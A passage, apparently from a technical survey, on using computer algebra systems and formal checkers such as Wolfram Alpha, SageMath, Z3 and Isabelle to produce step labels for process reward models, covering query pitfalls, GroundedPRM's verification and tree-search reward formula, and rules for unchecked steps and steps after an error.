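Logarithms have the same problem in a less obvious form. The rule log(xy) = log x + log y holds for positive numbers. A CAS also gives negative numbers complex logarithms, choosing one of infinitely many values for each. With the standard choice, x = y = −1 gives log 1 = 0 on the left and iπ + iπ = 2πi on the right. A program that samples negative numbers will therefore reject a correct step in a problem about positive ones.

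Two correct antiderivatives of the same function may differ by a constant. For example, sin²x and −½ cos 2x are both antiderivatives of sin 2x, but they differ by ½. If a solution gives sin²x and the tool returns −½ cos 2x, comparing them directly makes the solution look wrong. The labeller should instead differentiate the solution's answer and compare the result with sin 2x.

Dividing by something that may be zero can hide an error. A CAS will usually simplify (x² − 1)/(x − 1) to x + 1, although the original fraction is undefined at x = 1, and random sampling is unlikely to land on that value. Dividing both sides of an equation can also lose a root. For example, dividing x² = x by x leaves only x = 1, and only a completeness query would catch the missing root x = 0.

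Squaring both sides of an equation can add a root. For example, √(x + 2) = x becomes x + 2 = x², which has the solutions 2 and −1. Only 2 solves the original equation, because at x = −1 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The squaring step is still correct, because it requires only that every solution of the original equation also solve the new one. A labeller who compares the two solution sets will wrongly reject the step. The mistake comes later, if the worked solution gives −1 as an answer.

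Rounding can make the check reject a correct step or accept a false one. A step that gives 2/7 as 0.286 is off by about 0.0003, so a strict comparison rejects it even though the rounding is correct. The labeller can allow for this by accepting a difference of up to half a unit in the last digit written. But a tolerance can also let a false claim through, such as the claim that e^(π√163) equals the whole number 262,537,412,640,768,744. The two differ by less than a trillionth. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can't distinguish them because it carries only about 16 digits, but a CAS working to 40 digits can.

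### Four outcomes

Elimelech and colleagues have their checker return one of four outcomes, which suit labelling as well:

- **Holds:** the program has proved the claim, or both sides agree at every point tested.
- **Fails:** the program has found a counterexample or a contradiction.
- **Cannot be evaluated:** the program could not interpret the query or had no method for it.
- **Timed out:** the program reached its time limit before it had an answer.

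Only a failed claim counts against the step. The last two outcomes describe what happened to the program, and a true claim can produce either. For example, the last digit of 7^(7^(7^7)) is 3, but a program that tries to compute the whole number will never finish, because the number has too many digits to store. If the query is only for the remainder after division by 10, and the program reduces the exponents as it goes, it returns the answer immediately.

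To sort Wolfram Alpha's replies into these four groups, a program needs to read more than the result. According to Wolfram's reference for its full API, the `success` field shows whether the service understood the input. It doesn't show whether the claim is true. A reply with `success="true"` can also lack parts that timed out. In one of Wolfram's examples, a query for the population of France returned a result in 6.3 seconds, along with a list of seven categories that had timed out. By default, the service allows 5 seconds for interpreting a query, 3 for computing results and 20 in total.

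Wolfram Alpha may also try to repair a query, for instance by correcting spelling or mismatched brackets, and attach a warning. Changing the brackets can change the claim, as the flattened fraction x + 1/x − 1 shows. A labelling program should therefore set aside any reply with such a warning until it has compared the service's interpretation with the original query. Wolfram's API for language models returns error 501, sometimes with suggested alternatives, when it can't interpret an input, and this result also means "cannot be evaluated".

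Most failures that Snopov and Magai recorded in SageMath came from badly written code. Their 15 systems produced 2,547 exceptions (errors that stop the code) on 133 problems. In 664 cases the code used an undefined name, typically because it relied on a variable from an earlier call and each call started a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for 31 of the exceptions and DeepSeek 3.2 for 459, so if a failed call counted as a wrong step, the labels would depend heavily on which model wrote the queries.

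Such queries are worth repairing and retrying. After a failed call, the next one succeeded 69 to 77% of the time for five of the systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only 16% of the time for Claude Sonnet 5, which kept retrying versions of a computation that was too large to finish. After a time-out, the labeller usually needs a different query, such as the one for the remainder above. If the second attempt also fails, the step remains unchecked, and the labeller has to decide separately how to use it in training.

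### How far to trust the software

Computer algebra systems have bugs, even in exact arithmetic. In *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (2014), Durán, Pérez and Varona describe errors in Mathematica's determinants of matrices with very large integer entries. When they computed the determinant of one 14-by-14 matrix twice, they got two different values, both wrong. No rounding should have been involved, since the determinant of an integer matrix is an integer.

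School and competition solutions rarely contain numbers of that size, so a wrong label is probably much more likely to come from a bad query than from a bug. But a bug in a common operation would be harder to notice, because it would mislabel every step of the same kind in the same way. A labeller can guard against this by running a sample of the checks through a second, independent system. SageMath includes SymPy and can pass some work to it, so matching results from the two may come from the same code.

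### CAS access on research-level problems

Snopov and Magai's main experiment tested whether a computer algebra system helps language models solve problems, which is a different task from labelling steps. They took 133 problems from RealMath, which draws on recent research papers. Each of the 15 systems attempted every problem twice, once by reasoning alone and once with up to 15 tool calls to run SageMath code or look up documentation.

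All 15 models did better with the tools, by an average of 9.7 percentage points. Qwen 3.7-Max gained the most, rising from 42.1% to 69.9%. GPT-5.5 had the highest final score, rising from 67.7% to 75.2% by solving ten more problems. Kimi K2.7 solved only two more, despite making over 1,400 calls. The gain varied by subject, from 18.7 points in combinatorics, where a program can often list every case, to 2.2 in partial differential equations.

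These gains probably overstate what a CAS adds to research mathematics in general, because the researchers selected problems that suited SageMath and had answers a program could compare. The tool setting also allowed repeated attempts and documentation searches, so the gains may not all come from SageMath. Using the tools multiplied the number of tokens per problem by between 4.5 and 99, depending on the system. On four problems, at least one system found the answer by reasoning alone, but none found it with the tools.

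How the models used SageMath is more relevant to labelling. The four best models typically finished within three or four rounds, and the researchers conclude that these models mainly reasoned their way to an answer and then checked it with SageMath. Weaker models tended to search for the answer by computation and often used all 15 calls.

GPT-5.5 also used SageMath to search for an answer. One problem was to find a formula for the torsion order, a whole number attached to a knot, in a family of knots indexed by p. GPT-5.5 computed a related sequence of numbers for each p from 2 to 6. The largest number in each sequence was p − 1, so it proposed p − 1 as the general formula. As with the remainders after division by 32, the computations were correct but did not prove the general claim.

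## Deciding whether the tool's answer bears on the step

Suppose a solution cancels the two 6s in 16/64 and writes 1/4. SymPy confirms that the two fractions are equal, but this checks only the value, not the method. The step is still wrong, because cancelling matching digits isn't a valid rule. The same method would turn 12/24, which equals 1/2, into 1/4.

A CAS receives only the query, not the step, so someone or something else has to judge whether its answer settles the claim the step makes. A language model can make this relevance judgement separately for each step, or a developer can make it in advance by fixing which queries to run and which outputs count as a pass. GroundedPRM uses a language model.

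### GroundedPRM's verification prompt

In the main text, Zhang and colleagues describe a mechanical procedure that parses Wolfram Alpha's response to each query into a label of +1 for a correct step or −1 for an incorrect one. On the project page, they contrast this procedure with a language model's self-evaluation and say the procedure provides "ground-truth correctness signals at each step".

However, for verification they prompt a language model to analyse the step for logical consistency, judge whether Wolfram Alpha's response is relevant, and write the label with an explanation. The "tool-verified" label is therefore the language model's judgment, made with access to the tool's answer.

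A model is useful here. If the response is "x = 14 and y = 6" and the step gives only x = 14, a simple comparison program might report a mismatch, but a model can recognise that the step makes no claim about y. A model can also disregard a response when Wolfram Alpha has misinterpreted the query.

But the label can then differ from the tool's answer. The model may treat an irrelevant response as confirmation, dismiss a relevant one, or rely on its own analysis of the step. It has only two labels, so it must pick one even when the response is irrelevant. In that case, the label is no better than an ordinary LLM judge's. Zhang's team removed solutions that the tool couldn't verify, but they don't explain how they identified those solutions or report how often the model disregarded a response.

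Other systems also have a model interpret the tool's output. *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data* (2025) describes one called GenPRM, which reasons about a step in words, then writes and runs Python code to check it. Its verdict depends on the reasoning, the code and the result.

It isn't clear which model reads Wolfram Alpha's answers in GroundedPRM. Users of the code that Zhang and colleagues released have to connect two models. The instructions give two examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of a larger DeepSeek model, but don't assign either to the verification prompt. The trained reward model's explanations often contain phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check", which are typical of DeepSeek's reasoning models, so the second model may well have written the explanations that the reward model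 learned from. If so, some of GroundedPRM's improvement may come from imitating a larger model's judgement and not from Wolfram Alpha.

### The linear-system example

The paper's example with x + y = 20 and 60x − 30y = 660 shows how a query can miss the claim in a step. The step simplifies 60x − 30(20 − x) = 660 to x = 14. Written out in full, the algebra is:

60x − 600 + 30x = 660
90x = 1260
x = 14.

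The query solves the original pair of equations instead, so it confirms the value of x but doesn't test the simplification. In its explanation, the language model expands the equation to 60x − 600 + 30x = 660 before citing the tool's result, so the model, not Wolfram Alpha, checked the expansion.

The label is correct here because the step is correct. But suppose the solver had written this instead:

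60x − 600 − 30x = 660
30x = 1260
x = 14.

The sign of the second 30x is wrong, and 1260/30 is 42, not 14. The two mistakes cancel out, so the original query would still return x = 14 and the step could pass.

A narrower query is better but not always enough. In Wolfram's notation, one could send

`Solve[60x - 30(20 - x) == 660, x]`

This tests whether x = 14 follows from the equation at the start of the step, without using the rest of the problem. It would still pass the faulty version above, because that version starts from the same equation and ends with the correct value. To catch both mistakes, the labeller must check each line against the one before it. Solving 60x − 600 − 30x = 660, for instance, gives x = 42.

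The narrower query also omits the original substitution of 20 − x for y. If an earlier step made that substitution, the check belongs with that step. If the current step made it, the labeller needs another query to test that 60x − 30y becomes 60x − 30(20 − x) when y = 20 − x.

### Common mismatches

The table lists several ways a correct answer from the tool can lead to a wrong label.

| Mismatch | What the step says | What the tool checks | Likely wrong label |
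|---|---|---|---|
| Misread query | The derivative of ½ ln x is 1/2x, meaning 1/(2x) | Whether the derivative equals x/2; it does not | False reject |
| Missing assumption | n is even, so (−1)ⁿ = 1 | Whether (−1)ⁿ = 1 for every whole number n; n = 3 is a counterexample | False reject |
| Right conclusion by an invalid inference | Cancel the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | Whether 16/64 = 1/4; it does | False accept |
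| Correct arithmetic on a false premise | Two sides of a triangle are 5 and 12, so the third is √(5² + 12²) = 13, although the angle between them is 60° | Whether √(5² + 12²) = 13; it does | False accept |
| True but incomplete answer | For 0 ≤ x < 2π, the solution of sin x = ½ is x = π/6 | Whether sin(π/6) = ½; it does | False accept |

A language model that reads the answers has a fair chance of spotting a misread query, because Wolfram Alpha usually displays its interpretation of the input. The model can also spot an assumption missing from the query by comparing the query with the step. In both cases the tool's answer disagrees with the step, which at least gives the model a reason to check again.

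The false accepts are harder to catch because the tool confirms a claim in the step. For the triangle, the labeller needs to base the query on the facts in the problem. With an angle of 60° between the two sides, the third side is √(5² + 12² − 2 × 5 × 12 × cos 60°) = √109, or about 10.4. For sin x = ½, the labeller has to ask for every solution in the interval, which also gives 5π/6.

The labeller also has to find the step that introduced a false premise. The triangle step is wrong if it introduces the right angle itself, but if it takes the right angle from an earlier step, the first error is in that earlier step.

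In problems with diagrams, a solver can also introduce a false premise by misreading the picture. *Grounding the Score* (2026) checks the premises separately. A model extracts constraints from the image and the question, and the system compares them with a checklist of visual facts written by the model that solves the problem. The closer the match, the more weight the system gives to the step scores. This helped many of the LLM judges tested to separate right steps from wrong ones, without retraining. The approach still depends on a model to read the image correctly, but it keeps confidence in the premise separate from confidence in the calculation.

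### The greatest-common-factor case

Zhang's team present one example as evidence that mathematical tools catch simple arithmetic errors but often miss deeper flaws in logic. A problem asks for the greatest common factor of 180 and 168. The step gives these factorisations:

180 = 2² × 3² × 5
168 = 2³ × 7.

The second is wrong because it leaves out a factor of 3. The correct factorisation is 168 = 2³ × 3 × 7, and the greatest common factor is 2² × 3 = 12.

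The judgement in the example comes from the step-only variant of GroundedPRM, a reward model trained on labels that ignored whether the final answer was correct. Its written reasoning factorises 168 correctly and identifies the missing 3, but then explains the omission as possibly a partial list of factors or a typing error. It also treats the step as having found the greatest common factor, 12, although the step stops at the two factorisations. It accepts the step "despite a possible error in the factorization of 168".

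A CAS would catch this error, since 2³ × 7 is 56, not 168. The example includes no Wolfram Alpha query or response, so the model had no tool answer to misread. It shows what a trained reward model wrote about the step, not a label from its training data. The model may have learned from poor labels or learned imperfectly from good ones, and we can't tell which from the example.

This example shows how a relevance judgement can go wrong even when the right calculation is available. The model had the correct factorisation in its own reasoning but replaced the step's claim with a more favourable one. It could do the same with an answer from a tool. If a labeller asked Wolfram Alpha for the greatest common factor, the correct answer of 12 might even reinforce the model's reason for accepting the step. Checking whether 168 = 2³ × 7 would show that the step is wrong.

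The full version of GroundedPRM rejects the step, with the explanation that the greatest common factor hasn't been calculated yet. Zhang and colleagues credit this to combining step checks with final-answer correctness during training. That may have helped, but one selected example can't establish it, and the omission can be spotted without knowing the final answer.

The explanations also need checking, even when the label is right. In the problem about a fraction between 5/9 and 4/7, GroundedPRM correctly rejects 26/41 and proposes 19/34, which is about 0.559 and lies in the required range. But its closing explanation includes the false equation 19/34 = 1/2. Anyone who uses explanations as training data should therefore check more than whether they end with the correct label.

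### Sci-PRM's three questions

A verdict on a tool call can go wrong at different points. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, separate these with three questions:

- Is this the right tool for the task?
- Are the arguments and constraints correct?
- Does the reasoning interpret and use the result correctly?

Sci-PRM is a reward model for scientific problems whose solutions include web searches or Python code. These tool calls are part of the solutions it scores, whereas a labeller's CAS queries are a separate check on a solution. The same questions apply to both. In the linear-system example, Wolfram Alpha was a suitable tool and the query was valid, but the answer didn't establish the simplification. In the (−1)ⁿ = 1 example, the query omitted the constraint that n is even.

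The Sci-PRM team labelled steps in two stages. First they ran the code and marked a step wrong if its code crashed or took more than 300 seconds. This is stricter than the rule for a labeller's own queries, where a crash leaves the claim unchecked. The stricter rule makes some sense here because the faulty code is part of the solution, although a time-out can still penalise a sound calculation. For the remaining steps, they combined rollouts with an LLM critic that considered the choice of tool, the arguments and the use of the output. They therefore still needed a language model to judge whether the result was relevant.

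They then tested several models as judges of individual steps. They scored each model by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted steps that are valid) and recall (the share of valid steps that the judge accepts). ProcessBench defines F1 differently. GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, scored 0.534 on steps with tool calls and 0.829 on other steps.

The gap looks like strong evidence that models struggle to judge tool use, and Zhao and colleagues interpret it that way. But the two groups contain very different shares of valid steps. A judge that accepts half of all steps at random has a recall of 0.5 and a precision equal to the share p that are valid, so its score is

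F1 = 2 × p × 0.5 / (p + 0.5) = p / (p + 0.5).

About 27% of the steps with tool calls are valid, compared with about 78% of the other steps. Because of this difference, a random judge scores 0.352 on the steps with tool calls and 0.608 on the others. That gap of 0.256 is almost as large as GPT-5-Mini's gap of 0.296.

The published precision and recall also make it possible to work out how GPT-5-Mini treated valid and invalid steps separately:

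| | Steps with tool calls | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are valid | 27% | 78% |
| Valid steps that GPT-5-Mini accepted | 64% | 77% |
| Invalid steps that GPT-5-Mini rejected | 72% | 68% |

GPT-5-Mini was slightly better at rejecting invalid steps when they contained tool calls, but it rejected too many valid ones. Its average success rate across valid and invalid steps is about 68% for steps with tool calls and 73% for the others, so the difference is real but much smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

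The results also vary by subject. In physics, GPT-5-Mini correctly judged 90% of steps with tool calls and 80% of other steps. SymPy was the most common Python package in the physics part of the training data. The low scores came from chemistry and protein problems, which often used specialised software. These results are mildly encouraging for using a model to review CAS queries.

However, this is only indirect evidence about the relevance judgement. The prompt told the judges to assess the code before running it, so they couldn't see the current step's output. The experiment mainly tested the choice of tool and its arguments, and hardly tested whether a model can tell what a result proves.

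In a separate comparison on protein problems, running the code raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, from 51% to 86%. (The paper gives the second figure as 81% in one place.) It also raised the average time per query from under a second to 283 seconds, largely because of calls to outside databases. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from the labelling rule, which counted any step whose code crashed as wrong, and detecting a crash is much easier than deciding whether a successful calculation answers the right question.

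### Making the judgement more reliable

The most direct remedy is to replace the model's interpretation with fixed comparison rules. A developer decides in advance how to test each type of claim, and the program applies that test every time. If the rule for a numerical equality is to compare the two sides, 168 = 2³ × 7 fails, regardless of any later argument about the greatest common factor.

A rule can also check where the contents of a query came from. For instance, the program could require every equation in the query to appear in the step or its listed premises. If the only listed premise for the linear-system step is 60x − 30(20 − x) = 660, the program will flag the query because it contains x + y = 20 instead. A flagged query needs another look, though it may still be correct.

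Fixed rules work only for claims that fit the available templates, and someone has to write and test each template. The check still depends on a language model if the model extracts the claim or writes the query. If the extraction omits an assumption, a strict rule can produce the same wrong label every time.

Another remedy is to have a second language model translate the query back into words. For the linear system, it would write something like "Find x and y such that x + y = 20 and 60x − 30y = 660." A reviewer can then compare that sentence with the claim that simplifying one equation gives x = 14. The second model should see only the query, because if it also saw the original step, it might describe the intended query instead of the actual one and hide the mismatch.

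This works well for missing assumptions. A faithful translation of the query (−1)ⁿ = 1 would include "for every whole number n", which makes the missing word "even" easy to notice. But translating each query takes an extra model call, and comparing the translation with the step usually takes another. The 320,000 queries in the earlier estimate would need 640,000 extra calls. The second model can also make mistakes, especially if it has the same tendencies as the first.

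A labeller can test the procedure by introducing errors into the step. Suppose the linear-system step includes the expansion 60x − 600 + 30x = 660. If the labeller changes the final answer to x = 15, the system query still returns x = 14, so the verdict should change from right to wrong, and it probably will. In a second test, the labeller keeps x = 14 but changes the expansion to 60x − 600 − 30x = 660. If the step still passes, the check isn't testing the expansion.

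The labeller should also make changes that don't affect whether the step is true, such as replacing x with t throughout. If the verdict changes, it depends on wording or notation rather than the mathematics. The labeller should repeat claim extraction, query writing and interpretation for each altered step, because reusing the original query would skip the stages where many mistakes occur.

*RelPRM* (2026) uses a similar idea to train a reward model for reasoning about images. A program verifies whether each edit to an example changes its truth. Training pushes the model to score true versions above false ones, keep its score stable after irrelevant edits, and respond similarly to the same edit in different wording. A labeller can use the same three requirements as tests without training a new model.

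Adding one truth-changing edit and one harmless edit per step would triple the number of checks, from 320,000 to 960,000. Testing a sample from each type of claim is more practical. The edits need care, because an edit meant to make a step false may leave it true. Even a good set of edits only tests sensitivity to the mistakes in that set.

The simplest remedy is to abstain. If the tool's answer doesn't settle the claim, the labeller leaves the step unchecked, even if the calculation succeeded. The verification prompt therefore needs a third option besides right and wrong, or the model has to guess.

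Abstaining on a step reduces coverage, and the loss is much larger if the labeller discards the whole solution whenever one step can't be checked. Suppose each step has a 5% chance of being uncheckable, independently of the others. An eight-step solution then has about a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of having every step checked. If the chance per step is 10%, only about 43% of solutions are kept. Those solutions would also contain more routine algebra than the original collection, because algebra is easiest to check. Keeping the checked steps and marking the others as unknown avoids part of this loss.

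### Steps that need no interpreter

A labeller doesn't need a language model to interpret the tool's answer if the solution is written in a language that a checker can process. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called FoVer. A language model writes each step in formal notation, and either Z3 or the proof checker Isabelle checks whether the step is right.

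One of their examples starts with three facts: A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. The goal is to prove C. The solution first uses A and "A implies B" to conclude B. To check this, Z3 looks for a case in which both facts hold but B is false:

(not A or B) and A and not B.

No such case exists, so the step is correct. The solution then concludes C from B and "A implies B". Z3 looks for a counterexample again:

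B and (not A or B) and not C.

This time there is a counterexample, for example when A and B are true and C is false. The step is wrong because it should have used "B implies C". C still follows from all three facts, so checking only the conclusion would have accepted the step. FoVer rejects it because the formal step lists the facts it uses.

For mathematics problems, the method uses Isabelle to check one step at a time. It replaces the proofs of all the other steps with the keyword `sorry`, which makes Isabelle accept them without proof. If Isabelle can verify the remaining step, the method labels it "correct". This takes about three seconds per step, so 20,000 steps would take nearly 17 hours in one process, or about 25 minutes with the 40 parallel processes the team used. Z3 ran the logic checks much faster, finishing all of them in under ten minutes.

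The finished data set contains 40,000 steps. Half come from formal logic problems and half from proofs about grade-school word problems, and half the steps in each group are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues trained two small language models on these labels and tested them on ordinary written solutions from ProcessBench. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen correct step a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than chance. Training raised the average AUROC from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

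This is good evidence that a model can learn from formal steps and apply what it learns to English ones. But the starting models had received no step-label training, so some of the gain may come from learning the task of marking steps, and the result isn't a direct comparison between labelling methods. The benefit was smaller when the models selected the best of seven solutions. With Qwen 2.5 7B, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.8% to 66.2%.

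FoVer can produce correct labels even when the formal version doesn't match the original word problem. In one published example, the theorem mistakenly calculates a person's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to their current age, which makes them roughly 2,000 years older. The training example presents the formal theorem as the question, so the labels still correctly describe whether each step follows from it. The mistake would matter more if someone transferred those labels to an English solution of the original problem. LeanPRM transfers labels from formal steps to their English counterparts, so it needs the two versions to match.

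Checking each step separately can also miss circular reasoning. Suppose the goal is to prove A from three facts: B, B implies C, and C implies A. A solution correctly derives C, then assumes A and concludes that A is proved. A check that takes all earlier lines as given will pass the final line, because A is already among them. Kamoi's team excluded logic problems that involve temporary assumptions, and suggested combining the step checks with a check of the whole proof for such problems.

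The method is also limited to steps that a model can write formally. The team chose logic exercises and grade-school mathematics to keep the process simple, and discarded solutions with invalid syntax. Harder mathematics would require changes to the checking code and more capable models to write the formal steps.

Formal labels may teach a reward model to be stricter than an ordinary reader. In one example, a solution rounds 245/45 (5.444…) to 5.44 to find a whole number below it. The rounding doesn't affect the answer, but Llama 3.1 8B scored the step 1.00 before training on FoVer's labels and 0.68 afterwards.

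## Turning check results into training labels

A tool check tests one claim, but a process reward model is trained on labels for whole steps. The natural rule is to label a step wrong if any of its claims fails and right only if all of them hold. Many steps fit neither case, because the tool couldn't settle one of their claims or found nothing to check. The developer needs rules for these steps, for steps that follow a mistake, and for cases where the checks and the final answer disagree.

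### Steps without a verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a collection of solutions contains 10,000 steps, of which 1,000 are wrong. The tool gives a verdict on 6,000 steps, including 500 of the wrong ones. It catches 450 of those 500 and falsely rejects 110 of the 5,500 correct steps. The other 4,000 steps, 500 of them wrong, get no verdict.

| Policy for the 4,000 unchecked steps | Steps labelled right | Share of these that are false | Steps labelled wrong | Share of these that are false |
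|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label them right | 9,440 | 5.8% | 560 | 19.6% |
| Label them wrong | 5,440 | 0.9% | 4,560 | 79.2% |
| Leave them out | 5,440 | 0.9% | 560 | 19.6% |

Labelling the unchecked steps wrong is clearly a bad idea. Labelling them right gives an error rate of only 5.8%, but the errors are concentrated in prose steps, which the tool mostly skips. Nearly every prose step in the training data would be labelled "right", including all 500 wrong ones, and a model could learn from this that a step without a formula is always right.

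Leaving out the unchecked steps makes the "right" labels much more accurate, but the data then under-represents prose reasoning, which the reward model will still have to score in use. In this example, the omitted steps are also wrong more often than the checked ones (12.5% compared with 8.3%).

A developer who leaves a step unlabelled should still keep its text, because later steps may refer to it. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* does this for steps in PRM800K that lack labels. It averages the cross-entropy loss over the labelled steps only, so the model reads the unlabelled ones as context but isn't trained to raise or lower their scores.

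Gaps in the labels are safer left empty than filled with the reward model's own predictions. The same paper tested filling them this way on solutions that had only a final-answer label. The researchers labelled a step right if the model being trained scored it 0.9 or higher, and wrong if the score was 0.1 or lower. The resulting model averaged an F1 of 2.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.5 for a model trained on the same data without these labels. The researchers used the predictions from the start of training, when they were least reliable, so starting later might work better.

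About a fifth of the "wrong" labels are false whether the developer labels the unchecked steps right or leaves them out. The tool rejects only 2% of correct steps, but correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 11 to 1 among the checked steps, so even this small error rate produces many false labels. To bring the false share down to 5%, the developer would have to cut the false-reject rate from 2% to about 0.4%. Rechecking the rejected steps with a second tool or a person is probably easier, since there are only 560 of them.

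### Steps after the first error

In the fraction problem, line 5 wrongly expands a bracket to get 5x = 6x − 7, and line 6 concludes that x = 7. Suppose the solver then adds line 7: "But 7/14 is 1/2, not 2/5. The expansion should give 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 14." Line 5 is clearly wrong, but labelling rules differ on how to label lines 6 and 7.

| Rule | Line 5 | Line 6 | Line 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label |
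| Mark everything after an error wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Judge each step given the earlier ones | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Mark steps wrong until the solver recovers | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

PRM800K and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follow the first rule. The latter reduces the labels for a whole solution to one number, the position of the first wrong step, on the grounds that "correct" may become ambiguous after that point. The rule is simple and matches ProcessBench, but it discards every later step.

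Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the ambiguity by labelling prefixes. A prefix is the solution up to and including a given step, and it is wrong if it contains any error, so every prefix that includes line 5 is wrong. This is the second rule in the table. The rule is consistent, but here it gives a correct repair the same label as the mistake. Their main analysis assumes that solvers don't correct themselves.

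The third rule suits a CAS best, because a query can take the previous line as its premise. Solving 5x = 6x − 7 gives x = 7, so line 6 passes. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) labels steps this way, according to whether each is valid given the ones before it. A reward model trained on such labels may give line 6 a high score, so that score alone would be a poor measure of the whole solution. The paper instead uses the lowest step score as the solution's score, so the mistake in line 5 still counts.

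Yang, He and colleagues (2025) propose the fourth rule in *Beyond the First Error*. A step is wrong if it builds on a mistake, and right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. They use a language model to apply the rule, but a program could also apply it to tool checks if it had a list of each step's premises. Line 6 passes its own check but relies on line 5, so the program would mark it wrong. The new equation in line 7 comes from line 4, which is correct, so line 7 would keep its "right" label.

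The choice matters more for recent reasoning models, which often go back and fix their work. Yang and colleagues tested three open reward models on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set had no wrong steps, and the other had mistakes that the solver later corrected. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B classified 98% of the first set as correct but only 88% of the second. Skywork-PRM-7B fell from 93% to 59%, and Math-Shepherd's model from 79% to 27%.

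They then trained a model on 1.7 million samples labelled under the fourth rule. Given 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, it picked a correct one 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of the other models. It also did better at judging individual steps, but that result is harder to interpret because a test labelled under the same rule would favour it.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* builds recovery into the reward model itself. For each step t, the model estimates a break probability, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability, that it fixes an earlier error. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is sound after step t, then

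pₜ = pₜ₋₁ (1 − breakₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) repairₜ.

When the researchers fixed the repair probability at zero, accuracy in guided search fell from 72.2% to 68.9%. Average F1 on ProcessBench fell less, from 65.8 to 64.5, as expected for a test where models only have to find the first error.

For solutions that often correct themselves, the fourth rule is best if the developer can track premises reliably. Otherwise, leaving the steps after the first error unlabelled is safer.

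### GroundedPRM's tree search

The labels described so far do not depend on the final answer. GroundedPRM incorporates the answer through Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. Zhang and colleagues ran it on problems from MATH, which come with known answers.

The search builds a tree for each problem. Each node is a partial solution, and each branch from it adds one possible next step. The root contains only the problem. Each round of the search has four stages.

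**Selection.** Starting from the root, the program moves down the tree by repeatedly choosing the step with the highest score:

UCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) ).

Here s is the partial solution, a is a possible next step, and Q(s, a) is the current estimate of that step's value. N(s) is the number of visits to s, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has taken step a from s, and c controls how strongly the search favours steps it has rarely tried.

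For example, suppose the search has visited a node nine times and c = 1. One step has a value of 0.5 and six visits, so its score is 0.5 + √(ln 9/6) ≈ 1.11. Another has a value of −0.2 and one visit, so its score is −0.2 + √(ln 9) ≈ 1.28. The search takes the second step despite its lower value, because that value is based on only one visit.

**Expansion.** When the program reaches a node that it hasn't fully expanded, a language model proposes three candidate next steps. The tool check scores each candidate +1 for a pass or −1 for a failure, and the program continues from the highest-scoring one. With only two possible scores, ties must be common, but the paper gives no rule for breaking them.

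During simulation, the language model continues from the chosen candidate until it reaches an answer. The program checks each intermediate step and scores it +1 or −1. It also compares the final answer with the known one and records +1 for a match or −1 otherwise.

**Backpropagation.** The program combines these results into a value for the chosen candidate, then passes a reduced version of that value back to the earlier steps.

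Zhang and colleagues used −1 instead of 0 for failures so that a failed check would actively lower a step's value. That leaves 0 free, and it would be a natural label for "unchecked". A developer who added this label would also have to exclude unchecked steps from the average described next, because they would pull the average towards zero.

### The reward formula

Call the chosen candidate step i. The results of the simulation give it a reward

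uᵢ = (1 / (T − 1 − i)) Σ dⱼvⱼ + βF, summed from j = i + 1 to T − 1,

and its value is

Q = uᵢ + vᵢ.

The symbols mean the following:

- T is the number of steps in the completed solution. Step T gives the final answer.
- vᵢ is the result of the tool check on step i itself, and vⱼ is the result for a later step j. Both are +1 or −1.
- dⱼ is the weight on the check of step j.
- F is +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if it isn't.
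- β is the weight on the final answer, and is zero or more.

The fraction in front of the sum divides by the number of later steps checked, so if every dⱼ is 1, the first part of uᵢ is the average result of those checks. The paper gives no values for β or dⱼ. The formula is undefined for the last step before the answer (i = T − 1), because the sum is empty and the divisor is zero. An implementation has to treat that step separately, presumably by using βF alone.

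Suppose a solution has five steps (T = 5) and the program is valuing the first (i = 1). Let dⱼ = 1 and β = 0.5. The first step fails its check, but steps 2, 3 and 4 pass and the final answer is correct. Then

u₁ = (1/3)(1 + 1 + 1) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5
Q = 1.5 + (−1) = +0.5.

The value is positive even though the tool rejected the step. A step that passes can also get a negative value. If the first step passes but the next three fail and the answer is wrong, u₁ is −1.5 and Q is −0.5.

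In the first case, the passing checks on the later steps exactly cancel the failed one, so Q would be zero with β = 0. The final answer makes it positive. With β = 0.5, all three later steps have to pass for Q to be positive, but with β = 1, two are enough. The final answer can therefore outweigh the tool's result, and how easily it does so depends on β, which the paper doesn't report.

Once the program has the value of step i, it updates each earlier step k on the path:

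Q(sₖ, aₖ) ← Q(sₖ, aₖ) + γ^dₖ (uᵢ + vᵢ).

Here dₖ is the number of steps between k and i, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the credit with distance. If γ were 0.9, a value of +0.5 would add 0.45 to the step just before and 0.405 to the one before that. As printed, the formula adds up these amounts without dividing by the number of visits, although the selection rule normally uses an average. Dividing wouldn't change a value's sign, but it could change which branches the search explores.

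### When the outcome overrules the check

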